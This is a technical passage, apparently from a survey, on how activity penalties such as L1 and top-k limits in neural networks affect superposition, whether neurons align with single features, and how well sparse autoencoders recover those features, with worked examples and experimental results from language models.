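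The theorems above concern squared activations, and an L1 penalty does not give the same guarantee. The neuron for 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ has an average activation of 1.4, and the two separate neurons have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, so the total L1 penalty is the same either way. For factors whose extreme values combine freely, Dorrell and colleagues prove that splitting a mixed neuron lowers every activity penalty with an exponent above 1, but they can guarantee only a tie for L1.

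In a complete linear code, the L1 penalty on spread can break this tie. To represent both factors with two mixed neurons, the layer could add a neuron for 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which brings the total average activation to 2.8. Using one neuron per factor, with directions of the same length, gives a total of only 2, so the L1 penalty favours narrow directions. The L1 penalty alone can still leave two narrow directions on the same neuron. Adding a penalty on the weights prevents this, because the read-out weights are smallest when the directions are perpendicular.

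This no longer works once the code can be nonlinear. The correction to Whittington and colleagues' theorem gives an example with four neurons:

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v), where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Later layers can recover u and v by subtraction, then use them to recover x₁ and x₂. Every neuron responds to both factors, yet for factors uniform between −1 and 1, the average squared activity is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same read-out weights. Activity is lower because a ReLU neuron can stay at zero for half the inputs, so it doesn't need a baseline.

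Separate neurons, with u = x₁ and v = x₂, have the same squared activity of 2/3, so the squared penalty does not distinguish between the two codes. An L1 penalty favours the mixed code, whose total activation averages 0.94, compared with 1 for separate neurons. Whittington and colleagues likewise found that adding an L1 penalty did not separate uniformly distributed factors at any strength they tried. They concluded that ReLUs help separate factors by keeping activations nonnegative, not by making them sparse.

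Feature sparsity reverses this preference. Suppose each factor is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. When only one factor is active, the mixed code has 41 per cent more total activation than the separate one. The mixed code's L1 penalty, averaged over all inputs, is higher whenever p is below about 0.88. Whittington and colleagues tested the extreme case, where exactly one of six categories was present at a time, and found that an L1 penalty alone produced neurons for single categories.

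The L1 penalty can still favour neurons that represent combinations of features. In the coloured shapes example, one activation of √2 replaces two activations of 1, which lowers the L1 penalty but leaves a squared penalty unchanged, because (√2)² = 1² + 1².

### Getting training to the aligned solution

Even if the best code has one feature per neuron, training may not find it. The effect of the learning rate on Jermyn and colleagues' networks shows this. In those networks, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

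A negative bias acts as a threshold against interference. About eight features were active on a typical input, and random unit vectors in the 64-dimensional input space have inner products of around 1/8, so the interference on any one reading is typically about 0.2. In one trained network, a neuron began to respond only when its feature exceeded about 0.4. When features were a quarter as frequent, which reduced interference, the threshold was about 0.3.

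Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron fired and the network could not learn. Weight decay on the biases then slowly moved them towards zero until some neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution. The method worked as long as the initial bias was more negative than about −√p, where p is the probability that a feature is active. For features active on one input in 64, this threshold is −1/8. In that range, 30 to 50 per cent of the 1,024 neurons became monosemantic, which is roughly 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature.

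Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the best networks. There were 33 of them when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together computed a nearly linear function that slightly raised the output for each active feature. This corrected for the monosemantic neurons outputting nothing when a feature is weak. A layer can therefore have a neuron for every feature and still benefit from some polysemantic ones.

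The L1 penalty made these networks about as monosemantic as changing the initial biases did, at a slightly higher task loss. Jermyn and colleagues describe the penalty as changing the loss to favour solutions with sparser activations, while the initial biases change which of the existing solutions training reaches. They suggest that one could use both methods, since they do not conflict.

Neither more neurons nor negative biases helped when too many features were active at once. Monosemanticity began to fall when an average of 16 features were active, a quarter as many as the input dimensions. By 128 active features, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. The network then had too little information to recover the features exactly, and it gradually switched to a different algorithm with mixed neurons.

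The method was also less reliable on a harder task, in which networks with 2,048 neurons had to compute the absolute values of the features. More monosemantic solutions had lower loss, but a negative initial bias often failed to produce them. The biases seem to have decayed before the networks had learned enough, and slower decay helped but required longer training. Training time also mattered when feature frequencies followed a power law. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so a network that looks fully trained may still lack dedicated neurons for its rarest features.

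### When only active neurons cost anything

Widening the layer gives each feature room for its own neuron, but in an ordinary network it also requires more computation. Elhage and colleagues imagined a network that performs computation only for neurons that fire. Widening a layer in that network would not require more computation, so the network would gain little from superposition.

Such a network can split a neuron that serves 99 rare features into 99 neurons, each with the incoming and outgoing weights for one feature. If only one of the features is active, one neuron fires, as before. If two are active and both raised the original neuron's activation, two neurons fire, and their activations sum to the original neuron's. The split therefore leaves the L1 penalty unchanged and slightly lowers a squared penalty. It also removes the interference between the 99 features, which lowers the task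 loss, so the total loss falls under either penalty.

An ordinary MLP layer must compute every neuron's input to determine which neurons fire, so its computation depends on its total number of neurons rather than the number that fire. If a layer with 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features and widens to give each one its own neuron, it needs five times as many weights and multiplications, even if only five neurons fire on a typical input. An activity penalty counts only those five neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for wider layers by leaving out connections at random, but leaving out even a modest share raised the loss so much that fully connected layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

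Mixture-of-experts models come closer to the imagined network. Their neurons are divided into blocks called experts, and a small router selects the few experts that run on each input. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition might help explain why such models perform well. For example, a layer with 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each, two of which run on any input, has 64,000 neurons but computes only 2,000. If the layer had to represent 100,000 features, a dense layer with the same amount of computation would have 50 features per neuron, while the mixture would have about 1.6 if the features divided evenly among the experts.

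In practice the ratio would probably be higher. A feature relevant to many kinds of text must be available whichever experts run, so several experts may need their own copy. Once the router has selected an expert, the model computes all of that expert's neurons, active or not, so there is still a reason for features within the expert to share neurons. The argument therefore predicts less superposition for a given amount of computation, but it doesn't predict that superposition will disappear.

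### Conditions to check

Together, the theorems and experiments suggest six things to check before expecting an activity penalty to align neurons with features:

- **Enough neurons.** Whittington and colleagues' reconstruction theorem requires at least as many neurons as factors, and Dorrell and colleagues' theorem requires more. In a language model this is the hardest condition to check, because nobody knows how many features there are.
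- **Nonnegative activations.** ReLU layers satisfy this condition. GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, allows slightly negative activations, and the gated layers in many recent language models allow large ones.
- **No rescaling loophole.** Something must stop the network from shrinking its activations and enlarging its outgoing weights. A fixed weight norm does so completely, while weight decay only limits the effect.
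- **Freely combining values.** Each feature must sometimes take its extreme values independently of the others. Hierarchies such as "French" and "French legal text" violate this condition, and so do features that always occur together.
- **A loss that does not reward partial information.** Cross-entropy does reward it, and so can favour mixed neurons unless there are almost as many neurons as features.
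- **Training that reaches the aligned solution.** The learning rate, the initial biases and the length of training can all decide the outcome, and an L1 penalty can lock in collisions that arise by chance at the start.

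## When a penalty makes dictionary learning easier, harder or no different

A penalty that leaves neurons responding to several features each might still make those features easier to extract with a sparse autoencoder. Dictionary learning works best when each activation vector is a sum of feature directions and few features are active on any one input. The directions must not overlap too much, and inputs with different features must produce different activations. None of these conditions depends on how many neurons fire, so a penalty that reduces that number can help or hinder dictionary learning only by also changing one of them.

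Bricken and colleagues compare dictionary learning to inverting a very rectangular matrix. They recorded vectors with 512 entries and tried to recover the values of thousands of features from them, which is possible only because nearly all of those values are zero on any one input.

### When two features give the same activation

A sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients only from a layer's activation vector h. If h is the same for feature A as for feature B, the autoencoder must produce the same coefficients for both, however wide it is and however long it trains. It can learn a direction that represents "A or B", but no dictionary on that layer can separate the two.

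Features in superposition are often separable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with three colours in two dimensions, where red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same two-dimensional vector. But if at most two of the three colours can be present at once, the vector determines their values exactly.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in a layer of 512 neurons. In the direction that their autoencoder learned for it, 27 neurons had coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the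 learned feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. The layer still represented the feature, although an observer looking at single neurons would have missed it.

A penalty that replaces overlap with merging therefore makes dictionary learning harder. In the pair code on 100 neurons, a dictionary can identify all 4,950 features if only one is active at a time. Suppose a stronger penalty forces the layer to use at most one on/off neuron per input. The layer then has only 101 possible states, including silence, so an average of 49 features share each state. The penalty has halved the number of firing neurons, but a dictionary can now recover almost none of the features.

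Features merge less completely if their strengths differ. When A always gives a neuron an activation of 1 and B always gives it 2, a classifier with a threshold at 1.5 can tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder is unlikely to separate them, because a single learned direction reconstructs both exactly, with a coefficient of 1 or 2. If the strengths of A and B vary and their ranges overlap, the threshold no longer separates them reliably.

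The distinction between A and B is also lost only in the MLP layer. A dictionary trained on the residual stream, which bypasses that layer, might separate A from B when one trained on the MLP neurons cannot. But training longer, collecting more data or widening the dictionary will not undo the merging in the MLP layer.

### How much overlap a dictionary can tolerate

Suppose that the feature directions are known and have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, give a condition for recovering the features. If the number of active features is

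fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2,

no other combination of equally few features produces the same vector, and minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients finds the right one.

If 2k is less than 1 + 1/μ, at most one combination of k or fewer features can give h. If two different combinations did, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. But each direction's overlap with itself is 1, and its overlaps with the at most 2k − 1 others add up to less than 1, so the directions cannot cancel completely.

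In the pair code, two features that share a neuron have an overlap of 1/2. The formula gives 1.5, so it guarantees recovery only when one feature is active. With two, recovery can fail, as in the earlier example:

{1, 2} + {3, 4} = {1, 3} + {2, 4} = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …).

Each explanation uses two features with coefficients of 1, so neither a limit on the number of coefficients nor an L1 penalty on them can favour the correct one.

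Unequal strengths remove some of this ambiguity, but an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty cannot make use of the difference. If {1, 2} has strength 2 and {3, 4} has strength 1, the activations are (2, 2, 1, 1). No other pair of features produces this vector, but the three features {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, each with strength 1, do. The coefficients add up to 3 in both cases, as they do in every exact explanation with nonnegative coefficients, because each unit of any feature adds 2 to the summed activations. Only a method that counts the active features directly would select the true explanation.

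If activations can be negative, features can instead have random directions that use all 100 neurons. With 4,950 such directions, the largest overlap is about 0.51, so the formula again guarantees only one feature, but two active features are now easy to identify. If both have strength 1, the inner product of h with each of their directions is typically within 0.1 of 1, while the largest of the other 4,948 inner products is usually around 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 picks out exactly the right two on more than 99 per cent of such inputs. Going from random directions to the pair code would cut the number of firing neurons from 100 to at most four, but it would make the layer much harder to decode, because the share of ambiguous two-feature combinations would rise from almost none to 96 per cent.

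Donoho and Elad's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two features at opposite ends of one axis have μ = 1, so the formula gives no guarantee, even when only one of them is active. Because the theorem allows negative coefficients, the same activation can be written as +1 times one direction or −1 times the other. A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU has only nonnegative coefficients, so it separates the two features when they occur one at a time.

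The guarantee remains weak in larger layers. With 4,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical pair has an overlap of about 0.03, but the largest overlap among the roughly eight million pairs is usually about 0.17. The guarantee then covers inputs with at most three active features. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, four are active on average, and only 43 per cent of inputs have three or fewer. No arrangement of the directions could extend the guarantee beyond 18 active features, because the largest overlap must be at least 0.027.

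Worst cases are also much harder than typical ones for the ReLU decoder that Ivanitskiy and colleagues study. Their limit of order m/log d, for m neurons and d features, applies to random sets of active features. For particularly well-spread directions, the decoder correctly identifies every possible set up to a size of order √m. With 1,000 neurons and 4,000 features, these sizes are about 120 and 30, ignoring constant factors.

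A penalty that narrows feature directions makes overlaps less common but can increase the largest overlap. Suppose that each of the 4,000 features uses ten randomly chosen neurons with equal positive weights, instead of all 1,000 neurons. About 90 per cent of pairs then share no neurons and so do not overlap. But about eight of the eight million pairs share four neurons, which gives them an overlap of 0.4, so recovery is guaranteed for only one active feature instead of three. Whether narrower directions make recovery easier in practice depends on how often the few strongly overlapping features occur together.

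### When too many features are active

Dictionary learning also has to estimate the directions, which Donoho and Elad's theorem takes as given. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the directions that produced them. They describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which the activations were sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and every feature was active equally often. Sparse autoencoders with 3,200 learned directions accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance, but in two common designs only three of the true directions had a close match. A third design, which limits the number of active coefficients on each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. All three designs were given the same kind of activations, so a dictionary's failure to recover the directions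 does not by itself show that the layer is hard to decode.

Even with the right directions, an autoencoder can get the feature values wrong. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified autoencoder, without biases or an L1 term, applied to features in superposition. They assume that the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, as they do in the toy models. The true directions are then optimal weights for the autoencoder. In one example, the first of three features has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis. For feature values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activations are (0.5, 0.2) and the autoencoder outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears. With three directions 120 degrees apart and feature values of 0.7,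 0.5 and 0.3, the output is 0.3, 0 and 0.

These errors occur because several overlapping features are active at once. Cui and colleagues prove that the errors vanish in the limit of extremely rare features, where almost every input contains at most one. In that limit, the correct solution is also the only optimal one if the autoencoder has as many learned directions as there are features.

Recovery therefore depends on the number of active features, not the number of active neurons. In the layer with 5,000 features that are each active on one input in a thousand, an average of five features are active per input, whether each feature uses 200 neurons or ten. An activity penalty lowers that average only if the network drops features or replaces them with combinations, and the dictionary can then recover only the remaining features or the combinations. If two features always occur together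 in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and no dictionary trained on those activations can separate the two.

### When active features hide one another

A top-k limit creates a further difficulty, because the limited activations are no longer sums of feature directions. Suppose that a layer has four neurons and keeps the two largest activations. Feature A adds (3, 2, 0, 0) and feature B adds (0, 0, 5, 4). When both are active, their sum is (3, 2, 5, 4), and the limit turns it into

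(0, 0, 5, 4).

This is exactly what B produces alone, so no dictionary trained on the limited activations can detect A. If B is often this strong, the dictionary will also underestimate how often A occurs.

Sometimes only part of a feature disappears. If A adds (6, 2, 0, 0) instead, the sum is (6, 2, 5, 4), and the limit leaves (6, 0, 5, 0), so each feature keeps one of its two neurons. A dictionary containing the directions of A and B can fit this vector only approximately, and the best fit leaves 22 per cent of its squared length unexplained. A dictionary with one direction for neuron 1 and another for neuron 3 fits it perfectly. Partial masking can therefore push an autoencoder towards learning single neurons rather than the features.

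How often the limit matters depends on k. If 5,000 independent features are each active on one input in a thousand and use ten neurons each, and active features do not share neurons, the active features need 50 neurons on average. A limit of k = 50 is too low for them on 38 per cent of inputs, while k = 100 is too low on only 1.4 per cent. On all other inputs, the limit changes nothing.

Training the dictionary on activations recorded before the limit applies might recover A in the example above. But the rest of the network receives only the activations that remain after the limit, so A would not affect the layer's output for that input.

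An L1 penalty does not change any activation directly, so it does not hide features in this way. It can still affect additivity through the learned weights and biases. For instance, a neuron with a bias of −1 outputs 0 when feature A or B alone contributes 0.6, but 0.2 when both do. The activations used for dictionary learning then contain a component that neither feature produces by itself. ReLU layers can contain such neurons without any penalty, but a penalty that favours negative biases may make them more common.

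### When neurons stop firing

A penalty can also leave some neurons permanently silent. If 35 per cent of a layer's neurons die and all its features remain, the number of features per live neuron rises by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.54. The count of firing neurons may improve because fewer fire, even though the features now share fewer live neurons.

In a layer with 1,000 neurons and 4,000 features, 650 neurons would remain. Under the classical lower bound that Shi and colleagues give, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must average at least 3 with 1,000 neurons and at least 5.2 with 650. If the feature directions were random, the largest overlap would rise from about 0.17 to 0.21. Donoho and Elad's guarantee would then cover inputs with up to two active features instead of three, so the share of inputs covered would fall from 43 to 24 per cent.

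The number of dead neurons is not enough to predict the effect of a penalty, because the penalty may remove features too. The ratio of features to neurons rises only if the penalty removes a smaller share of the features than of the neurons. If it removes 35 per cent of both, there are still four features per neuron. If it removes more of the features than that, there are fewer features per neuron, and a dictionary may recover the remaining ones more easily.

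A dead neuron in the network reduces the number of dimensions in which the network's activations can vary, whereas a dead hidden unit in the sparse autoencoder wastes part of the dictionary but leaves those activations unchanged. Autoencoders often have hidden units that stop firing during training, and Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such units so that they could represent something new.

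### Penalties that leave the problem unchanged

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, while an activity penalty usually applies to MLP neurons. An MLP layer adds W₂h to the residual stream, so a feature with direction wᵢ over the neurons has the direction W₂wᵢ there. The penalty may concentrate wᵢ on a few neurons instead of many, but training can adjust W₂ at the same time, so W₂wᵢ may stay the same.

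Suppose the penalty succeeds completely and gives each of 1,000 features its own neuron in a layer with 1,000 neurons. If the residual stream has 250 dimensions, the layer must still write all 1,000 features into those 250 dimensions, where they have to overlap. A dictionary trained on the residual stream must still recover four features per dimension, as it would without the penalty, along with everything the attention layers and other MLP layers have written.

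The penalty could still affect the residual stream indirectly, by changing which features the network computes. But this effect can't be predicted from MLP firing rates alone, and training an autoencoder on the residual stream isn't a test of whether the MLP neurons have become easier to interpret.

A network can also reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate. If all activations shrink by the same factor, the angles between feature directions stay the same, and so does every question about which features can be recovered. The training of the autoencoder may nevertheless change. Dividing h and the coefficients c by 10 turns the autoencoder's loss into

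‖h − ĥ‖²/100 + α‖c‖₁/10 = (1/100)·(‖h − ĥ‖² + 10α‖c‖₁).

The same α now acts like a sparsity penalty ten times as strong. An autoencoder trained on the rescaled network will use fewer coefficients and reconstruct less accurately, even though the features are just as easy to find. Rescaling the activations to a common average size before training the autoencoder removes this difference.

If the network shrinks some neurons' activations more than others, the angles between feature directions change, and so does each neuron's weight in the reconstruction error. No information is lost, because dividing each neuron's activation by its typical size recovers a comparable code. But without this correction, autoencoders trained on two networks that compute the same function may give different results.

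### The neurons as a dictionary

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the average L0 of the learned features. A penalty on neuron activity can improve both numbers even if the autoencoder learns nothing about the features.

For any ReLU layer there is a dictionary that needs no training. It has one direction for each neuron, and the coefficient of each direction is that neuron's activation:

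ĥ = h₁e₁ + h₂e₂ + … + h_m e_m,

where eⱼ is 1 at neuron j and 0 everywhere else. In the notation for sparse autoencoders above, M is the identity matrix and the bias is zero. The reconstruction error is always zero, and the L0 of the learned features is simply the number of neurons that fire.

A dictionary that uses the neurons themselves as its directions has zero reconstruction error, and its L0 is the number of neurons that fire. If 400 of 1,000 neurons fire on a typical input, its L0 is 400, which is not sparse. If a penalty reduces the number of firing neurons to 20, its L0 falls to 20 and its error is still zero. By these two measures, it is then better than almost any autoencoder trained on the unpenalised network, but its directions are exactly as mixed as before. In the pair code, this dictionary has an L0 of 2 when one feature is active, and each of its directions responds to 99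 features.

An autoencoder will not always learn the neuron axes. With enough directions, an L1-trained autoencoder can lower its penalty in the pair code by learning a separate direction for each of the 4,950 features. With only a few hundred directions, it cannot give each feature its own, and the neuron axes become a good alternative. If the autoencoder is allowed as many active coefficients as there are firing neurons, no other dictionary can have a lower error than the neuron axes.

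Bricken and colleagues checked for this when they examined individual features. For the Arabic feature, they looked for neurons with Arabic text among their 20 strongest examples and inspected the coefficients of the learned direction. They also searched for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature over about 40 million tokens. They found correlation more reliable than inspecting the coefficients, which in rare cases had led them to miss a similar neuron. Applying the same check to every learned direction would show how much of a dictionary repeats the neurons.

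A feature may really have its own neuron, so a close match with a neuron is not necessarily a failure. Telling this case from a mixed neuron requires information about what makes the neuron fire.

### Measures that use labels and interventions

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) use text with known labels, such as parts of speech or news topics. They apply the same measures to the coordinates of a model's hidden state, which they call neurons, and to the features learned by autoencoders trained on that state. These measures don't use L0 or reconstruction error.

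One way to measure overlap is to list the 80 coordinates with the highest average activation for each label and calculate the share that appears in every list. For four parts of speech, this share was around 38 per cent in the original model, Gemma-2-2B, and around 18 per cent in an autoencoder with about 16,000 learned features. The measure misses partial mixing, since a neuron that responds to three of the four labels doesn't count as shared.

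Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations under each label. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On a dataset with 14 categories, the average distance was 0.41 for the original model and 0.62 for the autoencoder. A wider autoencoder with about 65,000 learned features reached 0.68.

This score can be misleadingly high in sparsely activated networks, where neurons rarely fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give a neuron the maximum score of 1 if all of its activations come from inputs with one label. A neuron that fires on only one input in the dataset therefore always gets a perfect score. If there are four equally common labels, a neuron that fires at random on three inputs has a one in 16 chance of a perfect score. A penalty that makes neurons fire less could therefore raise the average score without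 making them any less mixed. Recalculating the score with shuffled labels would show how much of it comes from rare firing alone.

Interventions provide a more direct test. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed the activations associated with one label and measured how much the accuracy for that label fell, minus the average fall for the other labels. Suppressing a mixed neuron should reduce accuracy for several labels, even if the dictionary containing it has zero error and a low L0. Their own method suppresses an activation more strongly the more typical it is of the target label. With this method, autoencoders gave more precise results than the original model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the relevant neurons were set to zero instead, autoencoders did better in only 19 of 40, so the outcome depended heavily on the type of intervention.

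Both approaches cover only the properties that someone has labelled, so a neuron that combines two unlabelled properties may show no sign of mixing them. Labels are more complete for models trained on board games, because the positions of all the pieces are known. In a chess experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single learned features identified properties of the board. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised network scored 0.11, while linear classifiers that used the trained network's whole activation vector scored 0.98. The trained network therefore represented the board, but the autoencoders recovered only part of that information.

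### Comparing differently trained networks

Penalising a network changes the activations that its autoencoder trains on, so comparing it with an ordinary network requires some controls. The activations from both networks should have the same average size, and the two autoencoders should have the same width and train on activations from the same text. Comparing them at a single value of α is misleading, because the same α need not produce the same L0. It is better to train several autoencoders on each network and compare them over a range of L0 values.

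Each curve needs the neurons as a baseline, which is the error left after keeping the j largest neuron activations and setting the rest to zero, for each number j. If 20 neurons fire in the penalised network, an autoencoder with an L0 of 20 can reach zero error without learning anything. At an L0 of 5 or 10, the comparison shows whether the autoencoder has found a shorter description than the neurons provide, although that description may still consist of combinations of features rather than the individual features one wants.

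When two properties, A and B, are labelled, classifiers can help locate the cause of a failure. If a flexible classifier trained on the whole vector h cannot distinguish A from B, the layer has probably merged or hidden them. If the classifier can distinguish them but no learned feature does, the problem lies with the dictionary. If a learned feature distinguishes them but no neuron does, the dictionary has recovered a distinction that the individual neurons obscure. The classifier should not be purely linear, because linear decoders can fail on features in superposition.

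Another common measure is how much of the network's performance remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. Shi and colleagues call this loss recovered and note that researchers use different reference points, such as setting the layer to zero or to its average. The reference point matters even more when the networks differ. If the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.05 in both networks, but setting the layer to zero raises it by 0.5 in the ordinary network and 0.2 in the penalised one, the scores are 90 and 75 per cent. Reporting the 0.05 increase alongside the percentage avoids this problem.

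Controls that learn little are useful for the same reason. Korznikov and colleagues froze one of the autoencoder's two matrices at random values, or allowed its directions to move only slightly. According to Shi and colleagues, these controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A higher score in a penalised network is therefore convincing only if it exceeds the same controls' score in that network.

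Random variation can also be large. Shi and colleagues report an audit in which the standard deviation between repeated runs ranged from 0.2 to 23 per cent of the score, depending on the measure. Two single runs had to differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to count as reliable, which is about 90 per cent of the score for the noisiest measure. Comparing two networks adds variation between training runs of the networks themselves, so one penalised network and one ordinary network are rarely enough for a reliable comparison.

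Finally, the two networks may not represent the same features. If a penalty removes 4,750 of 5,000 features, an autoencoder may recover nearly all of the remaining 250, and every measure of the dictionary will improve. The improvement is real for those 250, but the network may have become worse at its task. The comparison should therefore include the task loss of both networks and, where labels exist, the number of properties a classifier can find in each.

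### Predicted effects

| What happens in the penalised layer | Effect on dictionary learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature gets its own neuron | Easier | The neurons already form the right dictionary |
| Some features disappear and the rest keep their directions | Easier for the rest, impossible for the lost ones | Fewer features are active and fewer overlap |
| Features use fewer neurons but still share them | Easier or harder | Fewer pairs overlap, but some overlap more and can become ambiguous |
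| Several features produce the same activation | Impossible for those features in that layer | The activations no longer distinguish them |
| Combinations replace features that occur together | Easier for the combinations, harder for the separate properties | Fewer features are active, but they have changed |
| Active features rarely need more than k neurons | No different | The top-k limit seldom removes anything |
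| Active features often need more than k neurons | Harder | Weaker features vanish or lose part of their direction |
| Neurons die and all the features remain | Harder | More features share each live neuron |
| All activations shrink by the same factor | No different after rescaling | The angles between directions stay the same |
| The penalty acts on MLP neurons and the dictionary on the residual stream | No direct effect | The outgoing weights can keep the same directions there |

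## What language models trained with sparse activations show

Researchers have trained several language models with penalties or limits on neuron activity, mostly to make the models faster or their neurons easier to describe. These models offer a check on the predictions above, but only some of the experiments measured features.

### SoLU and the features in small activations

An early attempt changed the activation function. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, introduced SoLU, which multiplies each entry by its share of the layer's exponentials:

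SoLU(z)ⱼ = zⱼ · exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_m)).

The SoLU activation function turns the entries (3, 1, 0) into about (2.5, 0.11, 0), shrinking the largest by a sixth and the second by almost nine tenths. More neurons had a recognisable meaning in models with SoLU than in ordinary ones. But *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites the SoLU paper's own caveat that lower activity can mask polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them.

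In the example, an activation of 0.11 is small but not zero, and outgoing weights about nine times larger would restore its full effect. A layer can therefore represent one feature in its large activations and others in its small ones, and anyone who looks only at a neuron's strongest examples will miss the others. A ReLU or a top-k limit sets some activations to exactly zero, so those neurons can't represent extra features through small activations.

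### An L1 penalty during pretraining

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added an L1 penalty to the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. Their aim was speed, and they wrote GPU code that skips most of the computation for silent neurons. The MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the input, one of which passes through a ReLU:

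h = ReLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A neuron is silent whenever its ReLU gives zero. When it is active, its value can be positive or negative.

Most of the detail is about a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and 5,632 neurons per layer, trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. The accuracy in the table is an average over seven multiple-choice tests.

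| Training | Active neurons per layer | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| L1 penalty, strength 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Same penalty, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Penalty phased in later, strength 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

The share of active neurons fell from 16 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while cross-entropy rose by 1.9 per cent and perplexity, its exponential, by 4.3 per cent. Slightly stronger penalties may do more harm. The main text reports essentially no drop in accuracy up to a strength of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but an appendix gives 44.8 per cent at that strength.

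Larger models activated fewer neurons per layer for each token, on average 39 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 24 in the largest (2 billion). All the models had 5,632 neurons per layer, but the smallest had eight layers and the largest had 38, so the total number of active neurons per token rose from about 310 to about 910.

Activity also varied widely between tokens. Fragments of web addresses such as "nih" and "gov" activated the fewest neurons, and the text after them is usually predictable. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. Even under the strongest penalty, when fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred.

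Going from 911 active neurons to 29 requires different gates, because merely shrinking the activations and enlarging the outgoing weights would leave the same neurons firing.

Cetin and colleagues count active and dead neurons and measure loss, accuracy, speed, energy and memory, but none of these measurements concern features. They do not test what the neurons respond to or train sparse autoencoders on the models. Two of the conditions for aligning neurons with features also fail in these layers. Activations can be negative, so a neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values, and the models train on cross-entropy, which can reward neurons that mix features.

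The penalty left many neurons unused. Cetin and colleagues call a neuron dead if it stays inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30 per cent of neurons were dead on average, and most died within the first thousand steps. Two changes to training almost eliminated dead neurons. The first was to shrink a dead neuron's gate weights after every step and add random noise to them. The second was to train for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then raise it gradually over the next 5,000. As the table shows, neither reduced the loss by more than 0.004.

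### What cheap sparsity implies about features

It is tempting to infer from these results that superposition survived the penalty:

1. An ordinary MLP layer represents many more features than it has neurons.
2. Without superposition, the layer would have to drop most of them.
3. Dropping most of its features would noticeably increase the loss.
4. The loss increased by only 2 per cent, so superposition must still be there.

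The third step is weak for rare features, because cross-entropy is an average over all tokens. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and losing it adds 0.1 to the loss on those tokens, the average loss rises by only one millionth. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss rose by 0.042, which could come from losing 42,000 such features, or 1,500 in each layer. The penalty could therefore have removed much of the superposition by removing rare features, while raising the average loss very little.

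Alternatively, the silenced neurons may have contributed little anyway. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested this on ordinary Gemma, Llama and Qwen models without retraining them. In each activation vector they kept the largest entries, up to a fixed share of the vector's L1 norm, and set the rest to zero. They then measured the largest fraction of zeros at which a model kept at least 99 per cent of its average accuracy. The activations of MLP neurons tolerated more zeros than the other vectors in the layer, and larger models generally tolerated more than smaller ones. Many small activations evidently make little difference to accuracy on these benchmarks. But the tolerable fraction varied considerably from task to task, and average accuracy, like average loss, is a poor measure of the effect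 on rare features.

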